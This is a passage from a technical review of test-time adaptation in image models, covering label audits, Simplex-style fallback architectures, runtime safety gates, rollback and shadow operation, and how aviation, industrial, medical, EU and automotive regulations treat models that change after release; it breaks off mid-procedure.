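Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C with slowly increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The running risk crossed the acceptable level at step 600. Their alarm fired at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images fired at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor never fired. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that monitor because the model was static, which keeps the monitor's threshold fixed and makes Assumption 1 harder to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues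 leave adaptive models to future work.

The simplest use of labels is an audit. The operator draws images at random from the log, has people label them, and compares the labels with the predictions that the system made at the time. Running the current model on old images would test the wrong version. With n labels, the Hoeffding inequality gives a one-sided margin w that the sampling error exceeds with probability at most δ:

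w = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), so n = ln(1/δ) / 2w²

At δ = 5%, a margin of ten points requires 150 labels, five points 600, and two points 3,745. The margin is valid for the average error over a fixed log, even if neighbouring frames are nearly identical, because the operator picks the images from that log at random.

An audit can also limit missed failures. Suppose 27% error is acceptable and the operator wants to catch any error of 40% or more. With 355 labels the margin is 6.5 points, so the operator raises the alarm if the observed error is above 33.5%. The chances of a false alarm and of missing an error of 40% or more are then each at most 5%. To keep both limits over a year of weekly audits, the operator can divide each by 52, which raises the number of labels needed to 823 per audit.

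If the operator runs both the adapted model and the frozen one, labels can also show whether the adapted model has become less accurate than the frozen one. Where the two give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. The operator can find those images without labels. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of images, and people label a random 100 of these. If the frozen model is right on 60, the adapted model on 25 and neither on 15, the adapted model's overall accuracy is about 0.2 × 35, or seven, percentage points lower. A random sample of all images would need about 500 labels to include as many disagreements.

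Rare classes need larger or more targeted samples. At the depot gate described earlier, where 95% of frames show an empty road, 600 random frames would include only about 30 with anything on it. The error rate measured on those 30 would have a margin of 22 points.

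## Running an adaptive model with a frozen fallback

When an alarm fires, the system needs something safer to switch to and enough time for the switch to work. Control engineers faced this problem decades ago when they wanted to replace software in running factories without trusting the new version.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described Simplex as a way to upgrade control software while it runs, even if the new software contains errors. In later terminology, it has three parts:

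- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified
- a baseline controller, which engineers have verified and which keeps the system safe, perhaps with worse performance
- a decision module, which determines which of the two controls the machine

In the 1995 design, a trusted safety unit handles the untrusted software's communication with everything outside its module, so a bug can't reach the machine directly. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. They invited audiences to insert bugs into the control software, and the pendulum's control did not get worse. Crenshaw (2008), summarising a later paper by Sha, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another.

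A majority vote among three copies of the same program doesn't protect against bugs, because all three copies have the same ones. A frozen model and its adapted copy have a milder form of this weakness, since the copy starts with all of the frozen model's mistakes.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The baseline controller can only help if it takes over early enough. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region R as the largest set of states that satisfies

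s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R contains no unsafe state

Here β(s) is the baseline controller's action in state s, and f(s, a) is the state one time step after action a is taken in state s. The baseline controller can therefore keep the system safe indefinitely from any state in R. The decision module must switch to the baseline controller whenever the advanced controller outputs an action a for which f(s, a) is outside R.

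Suppose a car's baseline controller brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s². The car's braking distance from speed v is then v²/(2 × 8), or 56.25 metres at 30 m/s. The car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. If the advanced controller's command would keep the speed constant, the car will be 57 metres away at the next check and can still stop in time. If the command would accelerate the car at 2 m/s², the car will be 56.99 metres away at the next check and need 57.00 metres to stop, so the module has to brake now.

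Aerospace engineers use the same idea and call it runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that currently break no rule from states that are actually safe. A car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person, and the system didn't have to diagnose what was wrong with the pilot because it responded to the aircraft's path towards the ground.

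### Outputs, parameters and physical state

In these terms, a self-adapting model is an advanced component that changes with every update. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the advanced component changes, because the verification never relied on it. This makes the architecture attractive for TTA, as long as the decision module checks the right thing.

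| What the module checks | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as confidence and class frequencies | Class collapse, sudden jumps | Confident mistakes with a normal mix of classes, such as swapping cars and trucks |
| Parameters, such as distance from the source weights | Runaway updates, corrupted memory | Harm from small changes |
| Physical state, such as speed and distance to obstacles | Dangerous actions, whatever caused them | Obstacles that the sensors miss, and harm that isn't physical |

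The system can measure its parameters exactly, but a small change in them doesn't guarantee a small loss in performance. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the language model that degraded most had moved least from its initial weights. A limit on parameters is useful when someone has proved how they affect the model's behavior.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, show what this takes. One of their examples is a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller commands u, with θ and φ unknown. The system measures acceleration during the journey and narrows its bounds on both numbers. If the largest braking command is B, the train can count on a braking rate of at least

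θ_low × B − φ_high

With B = 1 m/s², θ_low = 0.8 and φ_high = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.7 m/s² and the braking distance from 30 m/s is 643 metres. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.95 and lower φ_high to 0.02, the distance falls to 484 metres, so the train may brake later. Feng and colleagues' method requires an advance proof that covers every value these bounds can take. Nobody has a comparable proof that links the thousands of scales and shifts in an image network to whether it detects pedestrians.

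Physical state, such as speed or distance, is the best thing to check when it is available. It isn't available for a model that classifies hospital scans, because a wrong diagnosis doesn't change any speed or distance that could be measured.

### Perception models are harder to guard

Simplex depends on knowing the state of the machine. Sha and colleagues assume the state is observable, and Phan and colleagues assume both controllers have access to all of it. For a pendulum, a sensor measures the angle and keeps working even if the controller fails.

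In a car, the recoverability check may get its state from the perception model, so a perception error can make the result wrong even if the check itself is correct. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, with a pedestrian 50 metres ahead and another vehicle 120 metres ahead. If the model misses the pedestrian, the decision module uses 120 metres as the clear distance. This is more than the 56 metres the car needs to stop, so the module lets it continue.

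*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda, makes the general point that distribution shift causes errors in the description of the world that later components use. A monitor that relies on that description will have the same errors.

One solution is to detect obstacles a second way, without the neural network. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A geometric algorithm groups the measured points into obstacles, and the system brakes or takes other action if the neural detector has missed one that the car might hit. The algorithm doesn't classify objects, because avoiding an obstacle doesn't require identifying it. It is also fast, taking 40 milliseconds on one core of an embedded processor.

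The advantage of such a simple algorithm is that engineers can work out its limits. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that guarantees detection of an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the LiDAR. If a = 0.01 and b = 0, the system will detect an obstacle 80 centimetres high from 80 metres away. Engineers can then calculate a safe speed from the braking distance.

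The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not whether the camera model has read a traffic light or a speed limit correctly. It also applies only under the conditions in the analysis, and thick fog can scatter laser light as well as blur a camera image.

### Can the safety argument rest on the gate alone?

If the decision module blocks every dangerous action, it seems that the learned part could change freely without a new safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, set out when this is true. Their paper is a draft, version 0.5 from September 2026. They call the untrusted part the generator, and they call an action viable if it keeps the system within its safety rules and leaves the fallback able to take over. The result has three main conditions:

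- Before each decision, the gate works out a whole set of approved actions. With high probability, every action in the set must be viable.
- Only an approved action or the fallback can reach the machine.
- Before deployment, engineers certify that approved actions and the fallback keep the system safe, apart from a remaining risk η.

The probability of breaking the safety rules at any time during a run is then at most

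Γ + Σ εₜ + η

whatever the generator does. Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range of states that the gate considers possible. The term εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the gate approves an action that isn't viable for every state in that range.

At ten decisions a second, a risk εₜ of one in a million per decision adds up to 3.6% in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a gate that calculates the approved set by a fixed, exact procedure, which makes every εₜ zero.

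They also give a counterexample to a common design, in which the gate tests each proposed action separately. Suppose every available action is dangerous and each test wrongly approves a dangerous action 5% of the time. If the generator keeps proposing actions until one passes, and the test errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

after k attempts. That is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. Retries would do no harm if all the tests made exactly the same errors, but engineers can't usually count on that.

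This weakness could affect an adaptive model even if nobody tries to exploit it. If a system tests each updated model before giving it control, and tests the next update whenever one fails, it can make 50 attempts in five seconds at ten updates a second.

The claim therefore holds for an adaptive planner or controller if the gate meets these conditions. It doesn't hold for an adaptive perception model that supplies the gate with obstacle positions, because each update can change the gate's state estimate, and the old value of Γ then no longer applies. Wan and colleagues do allow the gate to use information from the generator if that information can only shrink the approved set. A car could follow this rule by letting the adapted camera model add obstacles to those found by LiDAR, but never remove any.

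Even an independent gate can't resolve every ambiguity. Wan and colleagues consider two states that look similar to the sensors, where an action is viable in one and not in the other. They prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the risk of approving a non-viable action in the dangerous state, β is the chance of withholding approval from the action in the safe state, and δ measures how well the observations separate the two (0 if they look identical, 1 if the gate can always tell them apart). Suppose fog makes a clear road and a road with a pedestrian look so similar that δ is 0.1. If α may be at most 0.01, then β is at least 0.89, so the gate can let the car proceed on at most 11% of the occasions when the road is clear.

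A gate can also meet its safety target by stopping everything. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter for simulated robots that removed 98 to 100% of rule violations on five of six tasks, mostly by discarding the robots' actions. The robots completed none of the tasks. A test of a fallback system should report how often the system still completes its task. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the untrusted component.

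### How far a car travels before the switch

Any delay before braking adds to the stopping distance. With a delay of t seconds, the car needs

vt + v²/(2a)

where a is the braking rate. In the ImageNet-C tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the label-free alarm took up to 25 steps to fire under heavy noise. At ten updates a second, 25 steps take 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 75 metres. At the car camera's 15 frames a second, however, 25 of the alarm's 32-image batches would take about 53 seconds to collect.

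| Source of the delay | Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the physical state | 0.1 s | 3 m | 59 m |
| 25 steps at ten a second | 2.5 s | 75 m | 131 m |
| 25 batches from one camera | 53 s | 1,600 m | 1,656 m |

If the LiDAR can guarantee detection only within 80 metres, a delay of 0.1 seconds allows a speed of about 35 m/s, while a delay of 2.5 seconds allows only 21 m/s.

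The statistical alarm is therefore too slow to prevent a collision at motorway speed. It can control whether adaptation continues, while a separate check of speed and distance at every step determines whether to brake. Sha and colleagues gave a comparable deadline for a group of three computers that monitor one another. The group replaces a faulty leader within two sampling periods after the fault becomes detectable, or 0.2 seconds at ten samples a second. That guarantee doesn't cover the time before a fault becomes detectable, which accounts for most of the delay with TTA.

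Engineers also have to show that the check runs often enough and that the fallback works in time. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) describes automated proofs of this kind for a car following another at 60 to 140 km/h, with a check every 0.1 seconds. If the car in front brakes at no more than 2 m/s², the safe controller can restore a safe gap within two checks. If it can brake at 5 m/s², the search found cases where the controller failed to restore the gap within two, three or four checks. A very aggressive controller did restore it within two, but the program couldn't show within an hour that checking every 0.1 seconds was frequent enough.

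Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't account for a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous path. A team that uses such a controller will have to measure its response time.

### When the frozen model is unfit as well

The source model can be a poor fallback, even though it has passed its tests and doesn't drift, because it may be useless in the changed conditions that made adaptation necessary. A frozen ResNet-50 correctly classifies fewer than 2% of the images in CCC-Hard. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10-C tests, switching from Tent back to the frozen model under heavy impulse noise would lower accuracy by 40 points. The work on monitoring also showed that an alarm can fire while the adapted model is still better than the source model.

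The frozen model is a sound fallback when the updates have gone wrong but conditions are still within the range of its tests, for example on a clear road after a long tunnel. The system needs a way to recognise those conditions that doesn't depend on the adapting model, such as a visibility sensor. Outside that range, the fallback has to be something else:

- **Slowing down or stopping.** This works if the remaining sensors can support it, though a stationary car in a fast lane is a danger too.
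- **Handing over to a person.** If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres in the meantime, and something has to control it until then. A hospital has more time and can send the scan to a radiologist.
- **Using another sensor.** The conditions that defeated the camera must not defeat the other sensor as well.

Changed conditions can also invalidate a fallback that doesn't use a neural network. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) makes this point about physical failures, which can change a machine's response so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Bad weather can have a similar effect. If a wet road halves the car's braking rate to 4 m/s², its braking distance from 30 m/s doubles to 112.5 metres, and a decision module that still assumes 56 metres will switch too late.

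Some fallbacks end the mission. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a six-rotor drone whose fallback is to cut its motors and open a parachute. A false alarm ends a flight that could have continued, while a missed alarm may let the drone leave its permitted area. They trained the switch with a penalty of 1 for leaving the area and a smaller penalty, α, for deploying the parachute. If we assume that the parachute always prevents an exit, and ignore the option of waiting for more information, the drone should deploy it once the probability of leaving exceeds α. A fallback that disrupts the mission little, such as slowing down slightly, justifies a much more sensitive alarm.

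### Shadow operation

A model runs in shadow when it receives the live inputs but its outputs don't control anything. Sha and colleagues included a shadow run in every software replacement. The system starts the new unit on live data, monitors its output until it settles, and then switches from the old unit to the new one. If several units are replaced at once and one switchover fails, the system can return to the old units automatically.

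An operator can run an adaptive model in the same way, using the frozen model's predictions until the adapted copy has been shown to perform well enough. After the switch, the frozen model can keep running in shadow mode, so that it can take over immediately and the operator can log the images on which the two models' predictions differ. This requires memory and computing time for both models.

Phan and colleagues also use the shadow period for learning, retraining their neural controller only while the baseline is in control. At each step they simulate the controller's proposed action, and penalise the action if it would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. They compared this with training on the baseline's replacement actions, using a simulated pendulum and 1,000 starting positions. Controllers trained with penalties never proposed an unrecoverable action, while those trained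 on the replacement actions did so from every starting position.

Test-time adaptation (TTA) has no penalty for mistakes, because it has no outside measure of what counts as one. Running an adaptive model in shadow prevents harm while it learns, but doesn't show that it has learned the right thing. To check this, the operator needs some labels or an independent sensor.

### Rollback to an earlier version

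A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier saved version, which need not be the source model. Saving versions takes little storage if the system adapts only scales and shifts, which total roughly 0.2 megabytes for a ResNet-50. As with a full reset, the operator also needs the matching normalisation statistics and other stored state.

Qin and colleagues measured how well this works for robot skills that keep learning in simulation. A new version had to pass a test on separate trial runs before it could replace the old one. The test blocked all 12 deliberately degraded versions, though they note that its calibration nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions. When they deployed 12 degraded versions anyway, a detector for performance drops caught nine.

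These tests used task rewards from the simulator, which a deployed image classifier doesn't have. Its operator would need a labelled sample from recent conditions, and labelling is too slow to repeat ten times a second. A practical system might adapt a copy of the model all day without using its predictions, then test one version in the evening. If that version passed, it would go into service the next morning, so it couldn't help the car with fog that arrived on the afternoon before.

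Qin and colleagues also warn that a rollback restores the old parameters, but the environment may have changed since they were saved. A version that passed its test in summer may be a poor choice in winter. The operator should record the conditions in which each version passed, and use the stop, the handover or the other sensor when no saved version fits the current conditions.

### Rules for resuming adaptation

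In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the baseline controller stays in control after a switch. They add a rule for switching back that is stricter than the rule for switching away, so that control doesn't jump back and forth. The neural controller can resume control if a simulation predicts no new switch for a set number of steps, or if the system is far enough from the boundary of the recoverable region. They note that the choice of rule doesn't affect safety, because the decision module can always return control to the baseline controller.

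That reassurance depends on the module detecting the next dangerous action. If the adaptive model supplies the module's view of the road, returning control too early can itself cause an accident. Such a system needs stricter rules:

1. Wait until an independent measurement shows that conditions are within the tested range, with some margin.
2. Restart from the source weights or a version that has passed a labelled test, and discard the weights that were in use when the alarm fired.
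3. Adapt in shadow first, and compare the model's answers with labels or with another sensor before giving it control.
4. Limit the number of restarts, and divide the permitted error probability among them, since every attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass.

If the alarm fires again soon after a restart, the operator should leave adaptation off until someone has labelled the recordings and found the cause.

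## What safety standards and regulators require of models that change after release

Even a system with a sound fallback may need a regulator's approval, and approval normally covers one tested version of a product. TTA creates new versions while the product is in use. Some regulators and standards bodies exclude learning in operation, some permit it under a plan they approve in advance, and some leave the maker to justify it in a safety argument. Most of their documents refer to "online" or "continuous" learning, which includes learning with labels as well as TTA.

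### Aviation requires a frozen model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its current machine-learning guidance, *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02), in March 2024. Section C.1 limits the guidance to offline learning, with the model "frozen" at the time of approval, and excludes online learning. The guidance is not law, so the exclusion is not a ban, but a company with a self-updating model has no agreed way to show EASA that the model is acceptable.

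Section B.4 would restrict TTA even without that exclusion. Aviation engineers give each piece of software or hardware an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept nothing above level C for supervised learning, and only level D for unsupervised learning, because the methods for showing that an unsupervised model works on new data are less mature. TTA learns from unlabelled inputs, so the level D limit would probably apply. EASA also rules out lowering the level of individual items inside the learned component, so adding a monitor inside the component wouldn't relax the requirements on the model.

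In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, quotes EASA's position that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Models must learn offline, and new models go into service through controlled and documented changes. EASA describes this as its position "at this stage", and the proposal is not yet in force. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

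EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The announcement lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions, and doesn't mention online learning. Developers can finish reinforcement learning before release, so its inclusion doesn't imply that a model may learn in flight. An applicant should check the final text before assuming that it covers or excludes online learning.

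A joint SAE and EUROCAE working group is writing a process standard to go with these rules, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes its W-shaped process, in which engineers design and validate the model in the first V, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware in the second. A model that changes after the second V no longer matches what they verified. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) reports that the standard went out for open consultation in 2025, and *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as in development.

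### Industrial systems need authorisation for each change

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Its 2010 edition has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Table A.2 in part 3 marks both AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Both entries discourage techniques that let software change its own behaviour, though neither describes an image classifier that updates itself. A team can still use a "not recommended" technique if it explains why and the assessor agrees.

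The rules on modification are a bigger obstacle. Under clause 7.8 of part 3, a software change starts with an authorised request. Engineers must then analyse the change's impact and repeat any verification it affects. If each TTA update counts as a software change, a model that updates every few seconds can't meet these conditions.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into three classes by how well existing safety standards can cover them. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so it neither permits nor forbids learning in operation. ISO and IEC designed its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

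### Medical devices can follow a plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA finalised its guidance on these predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

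- The description of modifications lists what will change. It also states whether the changes are automatic or manual, and whether they are the same on every device or differ between sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against set criteria and release the update.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will limit the risks.

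A change that follows the authorised plan needs no new submission to the FDA. Since a plan can include automatic changes that differ between sites, TTA could in principle qualify. But the FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. A TTA developer can specify the update rule in advance, but not which images will arrive or how accurate the updated model will be.

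### The EU AI Act addresses continued learning directly

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Read narrowly, this covers only systems whose decisions change the data they later receive, such as a policing model that sends officers back to the same streets. An image classifier's mistakes don't change the images it receives, but they do change the targets for its next update. A provider would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because both cases involve the kind of feedback the article is meant to prevent.

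Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation, under point 2(f) of Annex IV. The exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance", so the provider probably has to establish how performance will change as well as describe the test-time adaptation algorithm.

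These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws.

Article 2(2) exempts cars and aircraft from most of the Act, but lawmakers have to take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when they write the rules for those sectors. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to that section, which includes Article 15's warning about feedback loops. The exemption for planned changes is in Article 43, outside that section, so it doesn't automatically apply to aviation.

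### Road vehicles rely on a safety argument

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production vehicles. It doesn't restrict the AI methods a carmaker may use. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, to set detailed requirements for every product, so the document helps each project build its own assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

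Clause 14 covers the period after release, including periodic re-evaluation of the argument (14.5) and "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment" (14.8.3). A carmaker can go through those steps for a monthly release, but would have to automate validation and approval for an hourly update.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a model that detects stop signs. The model must detect a sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, and must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames with no sign. Hawkins then sets out an argument linking these requirements to the data, the design and the test results.

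Hawkins' example shows how much testing each update could require, although it isn't about adaptation. To show a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 59 independent frames with a stop sign and no misses. To show that the model meets the 99% requirement, the tester needs at least 299 frames without a sign and no false detections. One car that updates every hour for a year creates 8,760 versions, so testing each one separately would require about 3.1 million labelled frames. Video frames a fraction of a second apart aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. Instead of testing each version, the carmaker would have to argue that every version the update rule can produce is safe.

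ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 covers configuration management and change management in part 8 (clauses 7 and 8), and Annex C of part 6 calls for checks, such as error-detecting codes, that reveal unintended changes to safety-related calibration data. If a carmaker treats normalisation parameters as calibration data, an adaptive update would trigger such a check unless the software registered it as an authorised change.

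UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, relies on a safety case. Clause 5 covers the case, and clause 16 covers the measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold in use. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular technology, so a developer may propose test-time adaptation but has to provide the evidence for it.

Another ISO document, ISO/PAS 8235 (ISO, 2024), explicitly covers learning in use, but not for safety functions. It defines "real-time learning" and applies to information, communication and comfort systems in vehicles. A system that learns how warm a driver likes the cabin could fall within its scope, but driving and driver-assistance systems do not.

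### One classifier under two regimes

Suppose an image classifier with a ResNet-50 network re-estimates its normalisation means and variances every hour from unlabelled images. One copy is in an aircraft, where it warns the pilots about nearby traffic. Another is in an American hospital, where it flags chest scans for a radiologist. The two regimes treat the same hourly update very differently:

| Question | Aircraft, under EASA's guidance | Hospital, under an FDA plan |
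|---|---|---|
| Is each update a new version? | Yes. The model is no longer the frozen one that EASA approved. | Yes, in the maker's records. It needs no new submission if it follows the plan. |
| Who approves it? | EASA, or an authorised design organisation if the change is minor. | The FDA approves the plan once. The maker then accepts or rejects each update by the plan's criteria. |
| What record must remain? | The change, its test evidence, and operating data for monitoring and accident investigation. | The change, its test results and any failure to meet the criteria. |

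In practice, the aircraft can't update its parameters every hour, but its maker can collect images over several months, calculate new parameters on the ground, test them and release them as a documented change.

In the hospital example, the hard part is testing each updated model. If the maker uses a stored set of labelled scans and a new scanner produces fainter images, parameters that suit the new images can be wrong for the stored ones. The wheel-detecting channel described earlier shows how large this mismatch can be. The later layers are tuned to a value of 1.79 for a car in clear weather. With statistics that are correct for fog, a clear image of a car produces (5 − 0.5)/1.12, or about 4.0. A test on clear images could therefore reject an update that works correctly in fog.

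Fresh labels would solve this, but under the Hoeffding inequality used earlier for audits, a margin of five percentage points requires 600 labels for each update. Hourly updates would therefore need 14,400 labels a day. A hospital that can label 600 scans a month could approve monthly updates instead. The plan could also limit how far each parameter may move, but even small movements can do harm, so the maker would still need evidence of accuracy within those limits.

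Keeping the records is comparatively easy, because saving the parameters every hour for a year, at about 0.2 megabytes per version, takes less than two gigabytes. The maker should also store the time of each update, the images used for it and the exact software version. Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a missed tumour may come to light years later. A hospital that wants to investigate such a case will need to keep the parameters for longer.

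The maker might object that this doesn't count as a change, because the rule for calculating the parameters is fixed. Ordinary software also keeps internal state, and a camera adjusts its exposure without becoming a new version. This argument is reasonable if each hour's estimate starts again from the stored source statistics. The output then depends only on the current image and the last hour of images, and engineers can test the rule on many such hours. The argument is much weaker for Tent, because each gradient step builds on all the earlier ones, so testers would have to cover the whole history since the last reset. EASA's guidance doesn't make this distinction, so an applicant should ask EASA before relying on it.

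A model that never updates its weights but normalises each batch with that batch's own statistics raises the same question. A company that promises a locked model should therefore fix the normalisation statistics as well as the weights.

### The case for locked models

EASA makes the main institutional case for locking models during operation. It argued to Halldale that banning adaptive learning in safety-related systems lets innovation develop within clear and manageable limits. Offline updates also leave a record that auditors can check.

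A laboratory test result for a locked model still applies to the product in service. But if 10,000 cars adapt separately and each saves one version a day, the fleet creates 3.65 million versions a year. Two otherwise identical cars may respond differently to the same stop sign, and a fault in one is little evidence about the others.

A locked model also helps accident investigators, who can run the recorded images through the same version and see what it did. With TTA, they also need the model's parameters from the time of the accident. The car camera described earlier would produce about 840 updates an hour with batches of 64, and saving the scales and shifts after each update would take roughly 180 megabytes an hour. Storing that much is feasible, but only if the designer planned for it before the accident.

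The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI in aircraft should meet the same certification standards as any other system. It considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. That objection also applies to many frozen neural networks, but a model that updates itself is harder to track.

### The case against locked models

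A locked model stays the same while the conditions it works in change. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour. Its approval is still valid, but the supporting evidence no longer describes those conditions.

The FDA argued in a 2019 discussion paper that its traditional way of regulating devices was not designed for adaptive AI, and that the ability to learn from real-world use is one of the technology's main benefits. If every improvement needs a new review, a maker may leave a device with a known weakness in use for longer. This reasoning led to change control plans.

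Regulators who require locked models also recognise that data can drift after release. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends asking applicants how they will detect drift and falling performance. EASA's approach is to monitor the model and replace it with a new version when drift occurs. This works for slow changes, such as the arrival of a new aircraft type, but a new version can't be released quickly enough to deal with an afternoon of fog.

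Fast changes in the data are the best argument for TTA, but the evidence that it helps is weakest on real data. Frozen models did very badly on heavy synthetic corruption, but a frozen model beat all five adaptive methods on the two driving streams that Sójka and colleagues tested. Those results would give a regulator little reason to abandon repeatable tests.

A company can get some of the benefit of adaptation without letting the model learn in operation. It could prepare separate normalisation parameters for clear weather, fog and night, test each set on labelled data, and have the car switch between them using a visibility sensor. Because each set is fixed, investigators can reproduce the version that was in use. The company would also have to test the switching, and the car would still have no suitable parameters for conditions that nobody anticipated.

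## Building a safety argument for adaptation without labels

Unless a regulator excludes self-updating models altogether, the maker has to persuade an assessor with a safety argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), developed for the US Department of Defense, gives the main claim a general form: the system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. For an adaptive model, "throughout its life" includes thousands of versions that don't exist yet when the assessor reads the argument.

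### Four claims for the assessor

Safety engineers usually draw an argument as a tree. As Wei, Foster and colleagues explain in *ACCESS* (2024), they break each goal into smaller goals until evidence supports each one directly, and they record the assumptions alongside. For TTA, the main claim needs four others beneath it:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Effect of missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Updates stay within stated limits | Code that enforces the limits, logs of the parameters | Almost none, because a program can measure parameters exactly |
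| Every model the updates can reach is acceptable, or the system catches it in time | A proof, a test of each update, or an alarm with a known delay | Nobody can measure accuracy in the new conditions |
| The fallback is adequate when it takes over | Tests of the fallback in the conditions that trigger it | The frozen model's accuracy in those conditions is unknown too |
| The assumptions hold in operation | Independent sensors, audits, statistical monitors | Inputs alone can't show whether the link between inputs and correct labels has changed |

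Maharana and colleagues recommend that a system return to a validated static model or request human help when its performance falls below set thresholds, but checking those thresholds also requires labels.

The claim about reachable models is the hardest to support. A maker can prove that all permitted parameters are acceptable, validate each update before use, or limit the harm the whole system can do with a bad model.

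### Computing a certified region of parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a whole region of parameters in advance. They look for a connected region around the current parameters in which every θ′ satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures failure, δ is the highest acceptable average, and the average runs over data from the task the model has already learned. In their experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy. The procedure is as follows:

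1. Draw a box around the current parameters by giving each one a lower and an upper limit.
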